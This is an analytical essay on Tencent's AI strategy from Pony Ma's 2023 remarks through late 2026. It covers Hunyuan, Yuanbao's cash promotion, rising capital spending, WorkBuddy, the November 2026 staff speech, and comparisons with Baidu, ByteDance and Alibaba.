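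Pairing Ma with Charles Zhang is a bit misleading, because Ma's view of AI's importance was much closer to Li's. Zhang warned against blindly following trends, and in November 2025 he was still saying that AI should be "a tool for efficiency, not the strategic core", according to TMTPost's *Sohu's Charles Zhang Urges Rationality in the AI Era* (2025).

A Chinese commentary from June 2023, 扬帆出海's *超级VC”,又回来了!*, connected Ma's lack of hurry with Tencent's investments in two AI start-ups within days of each other. One was MiniMax, in which Tencent had reportedly invested about $40 million. MiniMax had already released a chat app, Glow, that gained nearly five million registered users in four months. Tencent could therefore delay its own chatbot while owning part of a company that had one on the market.

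The commentary also quotes Ma in the first person and is a better guide to his wording than the AAStocks summary. In it he says that "many companies" are in too much of a hurry and that it "feels" as though they want to lift their share prices. AAStocks seems to have softened the remark about hurrying, and the South China Morning Post's translation left out the hedge "feels".

Beyond these pieces, few reactions from May and June 2023 are on record. There seems to be no published reply from Li or Daniel Zhang, and no broker's note that discusses the remarks. No one appears to have argued in print that Ma was making excuses for being behind, though the suspicion would have been fair, since Tencent had no chatbot to show and his argument would have been very convenient for a company that was late. But Lau had been recommending patience since March, so Ma at least did not invent the position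 for the shareholders. By August, Dao Insights was calling Tencent's approach "shrewd" in view of Ernie Bot's reception.

When Tencent began testing Hunyuan among its staff that summer, Pandaily opened its report with Ma's comparison to electricity, but said he made it at a "financial report meeting" rather than the shareholder meeting. The report included his line about not hurrying to show unfinished products but left out his remark about the light bulb and his criticism of other firms. Pandaily also reported that employees who had tried the model found it "relatively smooth to use".

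## What Tencent's record to 2026 shows about waiting

Tencent released its Hunyuan model to business customers in early September 2023, less than four months after Ma's remarks. Tencent (2023) said it had developed the model specifically for business and industry. Customers could fine-tune it on Tencent's cloud with their own data, or choose from more than 50 ready-made models for 20 industries. Tencent also added AI features, such as meeting summaries in Tencent Meeting, to ten of its own products.

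That was close to what Ma had recommended, since the model already had uses when it came out. But Tencent still had no chatbot app for the general public. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, had released its assistant Doubao in August 2023, and Tencent did not follow with Yuanbao until May 2024. That nine-month gap probably mattered more than Hunyuan's exact launch date, because the feedback that Robin Li valued comes largely from ordinary people typing questions.

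### Keeping up, 2024 and 2025

Ma did not think Tencent had lost much. *三年态度大变，对于AI马化腾不想再等了* (roughly, "Ma no longer wants to wait"; 何, 2026) collects his statements on AI over three years. In January 2024 he told staff that Tencent could finally keep up with the first tier and that, although it was not the leader, it was at least not too far behind. He also forecast that no large "AI-native" application, one built around AI from the start, would appear in the short term, and said Tencent should therefore use AI to make its existing products more efficient.

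The forecast was already doubtful, since OpenAI had announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users two months earlier. In China it held for about a year, until January 2025, when the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and run. DeepSeek's chatbot app gained tens of millions of users within weeks. In February Tencent added R1 to Yuanbao alongside Hunyuan and began testing it in WeChat's search.

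This episode helps Ma's case. Tencent's own model was behind, but the company could offer its users one of the best models available almost at once because a competitor had released it for free. But Baidu and everyone else could do the same, so people who wanted DeepSeek's model had no particular reason to stay with Yuanbao.

Tencent's spending also rose. Ma told staff in January 2025 that the company would keep building up its computing power, and its capital expenditure was RMB 59.6 billion in the first nine months of that year. Tencent spent only RMB 13.0 billion of this in the third quarter, a drop that Lau attributed to the supply of AI chips.

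### A new team and a cash giveaway

In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. He also took charge of Hunyuan's language models and the infrastructure for training and running them. Lau later said that Tencent had rebuilt the Hunyuan team from scratch and that it had reached the first tier in China within a year.

This is awkward for Ma's 2023 argument. He had wanted to take time over the foundation, and about two and a half years later Tencent was starting again with a new team. Not hurrying hadn't given it a lasting lead in algorithms. But if Lau is right about the new team's progress, a latecomer with enough money and the right people can catch up a lot in a year, as Ma had assumed.

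The company was less patient about gaining users. At the annual staff meeting on 26 January 2026, Ma announced that Yuanbao would give away RMB 1 billion in cash over the Spring Festival, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes* (2026). Individual prizes went up to RMB 10,000. Ma hoped to repeat the success of 2015, when WeChat gave out digital red envelopes of cash during the televised New Year gala and signed up huge numbers of people for its payment service. Tencent was also testing a feature that let groups of friends chat with Yuanbao, which Ma said had been top secret. That same month, he still told staff that Tencent's style was to proceed steadily and that it had its own pace in AI.

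Yuanbao's gains did not last. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) tracks the main assistants through the first half of 2026, using figures from the data firm Xsignal. Yuanbao lost monthly users for two months in a row and fell below 100 million in June. Alibaba's Qwen, which had also run a holiday promotion, rose from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, then dropped below 190 million and recovered to just over 200 million. Doubao grew by nearly 60% from January to June.

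Ma's precedent was probably a poor guide. Someone who linked a bank card to WeChat in 2015 had finished the tedious setup and could then pay friends and shops, and the service became more useful as more people joined. Someone who opened Yuanbao to collect a prize could go back to Doubao the next day and lose nothing. Lau admitted in November that Yuanbao had not been as successful as expected. By then Tencent had sharply cut its spending on the app and was concentrating on making it more capable.

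### The leaking ship

In March 2026, Ma was still urging patience about at least one product, an agent Tencent was developing for WeChat. He wanted outside businesses to benefit from it without losing their direct contact with customers. He said that would take time and "cannot be rushed out", as translated in Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2026). On the call, management said it would at least double its investment in Hunyuan and new AI products that year.

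Lau also gave the best defence of Tencent's earlier caution. He said that when generative AI appeared, the company first used it to strengthen its core businesses, so that it would be better placed to invest in new ones. Tencent's advertising revenue grew 19% in 2025, against 14% for the Chinese market as a whole, and Lau credited AI with much of the difference. He had an interest in saying so, and Tencent's growing short-video service must also have helped, but the revenue later paid for a lot of chips.

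At the shareholder meeting on 13 May 2026, almost exactly three years after the light bulb remark, someone asked Ma whether Tencent had fallen behind in AI. He replied that a year earlier the company had thought it was on board the ship, then found the ship was leaking. He said it now felt as though Tencent was standing on the ship but could not yet sit down, and he hoped it would go faster.

Ma did not explain what he meant by the leak. A year earlier Yuanbao had been attracting users with DeepSeek's model, and Tencent had not yet rebuilt the Hunyuan team, so he may well have meant that the company's own model was too weak to rely on. Either way, he was correcting his earlier view that Tencent was keeping up.

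Yao was more relaxed when he spoke at a Tencent cloud event on 5 June. Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, quotes him saying that the second half of the race was "just starting". He compared AI with personal computers in the 1970s and expected many new opportunities beyond ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He thought that detours were normal and that companies needed to be honest about their shortcomings and patient in correcting them.

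The history of personal computers only partly supports Ma's view. Most of the companies that sold them in the 1970s are gone, and several of the largest fortunes came later. But Microsoft, founded in 1975, and Apple, founded in 1976, have both done well from being early.

### Spending and products by late 2026

Tencent published its third-quarter 2026 results on 18 November. Comparing them with those of earlier quarters gives a better idea of how far the company had moved than any of its executives' metaphors.

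| Quarter | Capital expenditure (RMB billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2023 | 4.4 | 3% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 13.0 | 7% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52.8 | 26% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 81.4 | 39% |

The rise of more than 500% in a year is slightly exaggerated by unusually low spending in the 2025 quarter. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, also pointed out that Tencent actually paid RMB 65.1 billion in cash in the latest quarter. He thought spending was at its peak and would stay near that level through 2027 before falling.

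Even so, Tencent's finances showed strain. The company had RMB 102.4 billion more cash than debt in September 2025 and RMB 13.7 billion more debt than cash a year later. Free cash flow for the quarter was minus RMB 69.1 billion, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026), though it would have been positive without prepayments for computing power. On Tencent's preferred measure, operating profit fell 6% to RMB 68.1 billion. It would have risen 8% without the new AI products, which reduced it by about RMB 15 billion.

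In return, Tencent had a much better model. It released Hy4 in November, and on the 6th the model ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a public ranking of how well models carry out tasks. Another version, Hy4 flash, costs less to run.

Tencent's most successful new product was WorkBuddy, an agent for office work. More than 10 million people used it each day, and together they consumed over 100 trillion tokens. Tencent believes WorkBuddy is the largest AI application in China, but that is true only by token count, and an agent working through a long task uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. WorkBuddy also runs on other companies' models, so not all of the tokens come from Hunyuan. But Lau said that at the rate of the previous seven days, WorkBuddy would bring in more than US$500 million a year.

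WorkBuddy had reached this position in about eight months. It is probably Tencent's best AI result so far, and it came from a team that moved quickly.

### The LinkTime session of November 2026

A week before the results, on 11 November, Ma and Lau spoke to all staff online at LinkTime, Tencent's anniversary session. A rumour soon spread that the company would dismiss half its employees. People close to Tencent denied it the next day and said it came from a metaphor in which half the staff would be an army, defending the existing businesses and making them more efficient, and the other half would be a navy, looking for new ones.

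The closest account of Ma's own words is 证券时报's (Securities Times) *腾讯谋变！马化腾：AI大浪已打来，不能还坐着欣赏*, published on 13 November 2026. In it, Ma said Tencent had always run businesses that needed few physical assets and was now running an asset-heavy one for the first time, which required different finances and organisation. He called the change a matter of life and death. He said its purpose was not to cut costs, and he hoped small teams could do big things faster with the existing workforce.

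Then he said that the wave had already arrived and that people could not just sit and admire it. They should feel anxious, stand up, find high ground, carry supplies aboard and switch from land war to sea war. He added that, frankly, it was already somewhat late ("坦率说现在都有点晚") and that nobody could go on feeling comfortably safe.

Ma was admitting that Tencent had been late in preparing its staff and organisation, which is narrower than taking back what he said in 2023. In the sentence just before, he had said that Tencent needed to find out in advance which of its people could board the ships and fight at sea. He didn't say that Hunyuan should have come out sooner, although a company that prepares its people late will usually be late with its products too.

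Tencent published its own notes on 16 November, and 凤凰网's *腾讯28周年司庆讲话全文* (2026) reproduces them. They contain the passage about the wave in nearly the same words, which makes the newspaper's account more credible, but they omit "somewhat late" and don't name a speaker for each passage. The 21st Century Business Herald, reporting on the notes, attributes the wave passage to Ma and the rest to top management as a group. What follows is therefore management's position, which Ma presumably shares.

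Management compared the current state of AI applications to early industrialisation, when people had only just begun to use electricity for lighting and did not yet have household appliances or electrically powered production. It expected the larger applications to come later, in production. Ma had made nearly the same comparison in 2023, but he used the light bulb to explain why Tencent need not hurry. Management now used the comparison as a reason to invest at once, saying that those who fell behind in the industrial revolution suffered for it.

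The two uses of the electricity comparison are hard to reconcile. If AI is at the lighting stage and follows electricity's timetable, the gains in production are decades away and Tencent has plenty of time. Management avoided this conclusion by saying that AI spreads unusually fast and can grow exponentially within a short period. It therefore relied on the comparison to argue that most uses of AI are still to come, but not to predict how quickly they will arrive.

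Management also said that if Tencent did not invest now, it might lose the chance to take part later. It acknowledged that prices had soared because everyone was investing at once, and that making money from AI was especially hard in China. It said employees should seek feedback, decide and act immediately, and that those who insisted on having every question answered before starting would have no chance. Robin Li had said much the same to developers in 2023.

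The notes also set out three principles for "people-centred" AI, a phrase Ma had used in his "huge pain" preface. AI must benefit humanity and society, people must control it, and it must strengthen human creativity. Management said it was investing so heavily because of these principles, and argued that the world needs many different AIs for AI to be safe. The notes don't explain how people would keep control or what Tencent would refuse to build, so the second principle has rather little substance, especially alongside an instruction to start moving before everything is clear.

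### Robin Li on factories and bubbles

Li spoke about electricity the day after LinkTime. He had a better claim to the comparison than Ma because, according to DoNews' *百度世界2026，李彦宏讲了一件所有CEO都关注的事*, "AI is the new Electricity" was the theme of Baidu's annual conference in 2016. At the 2026 conference, he argued that AI had not brought the expected economic benefits because companies had adopted it like a factory that replaces its motor but keeps its old design.

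For Li, the new factory is an "intelligent organisation". According to 新华网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), he wants companies to break down the boundaries between jobs, record the know-how that exists only in employees' heads, and give AI measurable goals so that it can keep improving. He said that the number of agents active each day inside Baidu had risen from 5,000 to 37,000 in a year. That figure measures activity and gives little indication of whether Baidu makes more money as a result.

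Li returned to that problem on 17 November, at a business summit in Shenzhen. He warned that fears of an AI bubble could come true if companies that had invested heavily saw no growth in revenue and profit, and he was dissatisfied with how slowly AI was spreading. He saw no shortage of demand but thought people needed time to understand the technology. The day before, Baidu had reported its sixth consecutive quarter of falling revenue, according to 凤凰网's *百度CEO李彦宏敲响警钟* (2026).

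Baidu's Robin Li, who had launched first, was now explaining why the benefits took so long, while Ma was telling his staff to hurry. Both had good commercial reasons. Baidu needed customers to adopt what it had already built, and Tencent had just committed to spending an enormous amount on computing power.

### Four companies and their assistants

Baidu was early with its AI assistant but does not have the most popular one in China, which suggests that being early is not decisive. The data firm QuestMobile ranked AI apps by monthly users for the first half of 2026, and 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) lists the top three as Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek. DeepSeek had 130 million users, and the assistants of Tencent and Baidu had fewer, since neither made the top three.

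| Company | Assistant | First release | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao | August 2023 | 382 million |
| Alibaba | Qwen | April 2023, new app in November 2025 | 167 million |
| Tencent | Yuanbao | May 2024 | below 130 million |
| Baidu | Ernie | March 2023 | below 130 million |

An app's release date is a poor predictor of how many users it has. Baidu's Ernie came first and is near the bottom, while Doubao appeared five months later and has more than twice as many users as Qwen. DeepSeek's app came out in January 2025, later than any of the four, and still overtook both Yuanbao and Ernie.

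Xsignal's figures are higher for some products, partly because they include websites. They put Doubao at 528 million in June. Yuanbao is far behind on either count, and its users are less active. The average Doubao user opened the app 72 times in September, and 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026) puts Yuanbao's average well below that.

The table understates Tencent's position because it leaves out Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat. About 30 million people a day were using Xiaowei by November, although Tencent was still testing it with a limited group. WeChat and its international version had 1.449 billion monthly users, so Xiaowei has a lot of room to grow.

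### Chips, reach and open models

Yuanbao was weak despite WeChat's enormous reach, but reach alone could not have decided which assistant people kept using, because Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu could all advertise one to almost anyone. In June 2026 Tencent's apps together reached 1.281 billion of the 1.282 billion people using the mobile internet in China, according to *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance each reached more than 1.25 billion, and Baidu reached 1.1 billion.

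Reach did help Tencent protect the businesses it already had. Lau's 2023 prediction that AI would threaten search more than messaging has held up so far. WeChat has gained about 130 million monthly users since then, while 杨 reports that search engines are losing users and usage time. Baidu's troubles are therefore weak evidence against launching early, because Baidu might have done even worse by waiting.

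In May 2023 Lau expected the chip shortage to pass. Five months later the United States barred sales to China of the H800 chips Tencent was using, and supply has been uncertain since. In November 2026 Lau said that shortages might delay the next Hunyuan model, although he expected less effect on answering users. A shortage affects all Chinese developers, so it can't easily explain why Yuanbao trails Doubao. But it makes postponing a purchase riskier, because the chips may not be on sale later.

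But by waiting, Tencent avoided buying a lot of hardware that would be outdated by now. Its capital expenditure for the whole first quarter of 2023 would last about five days at its late-2026 rate of spending. Waiting also did less harm because open models such as DeepSeek's gave Tencent something good to offer while its own model was weak. Ma could not have counted on that in 2023, when no Chinese company had released an open model of comparable quality.

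Tencent's record can't settle whether waiting was the better choice, because we can't observe what would have happened if it had released a public chatbot in March 2023. It might have learned from its users and built an audience like Doubao's, or it might equally have launched something as shaky as the first Ernie Bot inside an app that a billion people relied on. Four companies with different businesses, budgets and products are too few to separate the effect of timing from everything else, and the quality of the assistants alone could explain most of the gap between Doubao and Yuanbao.
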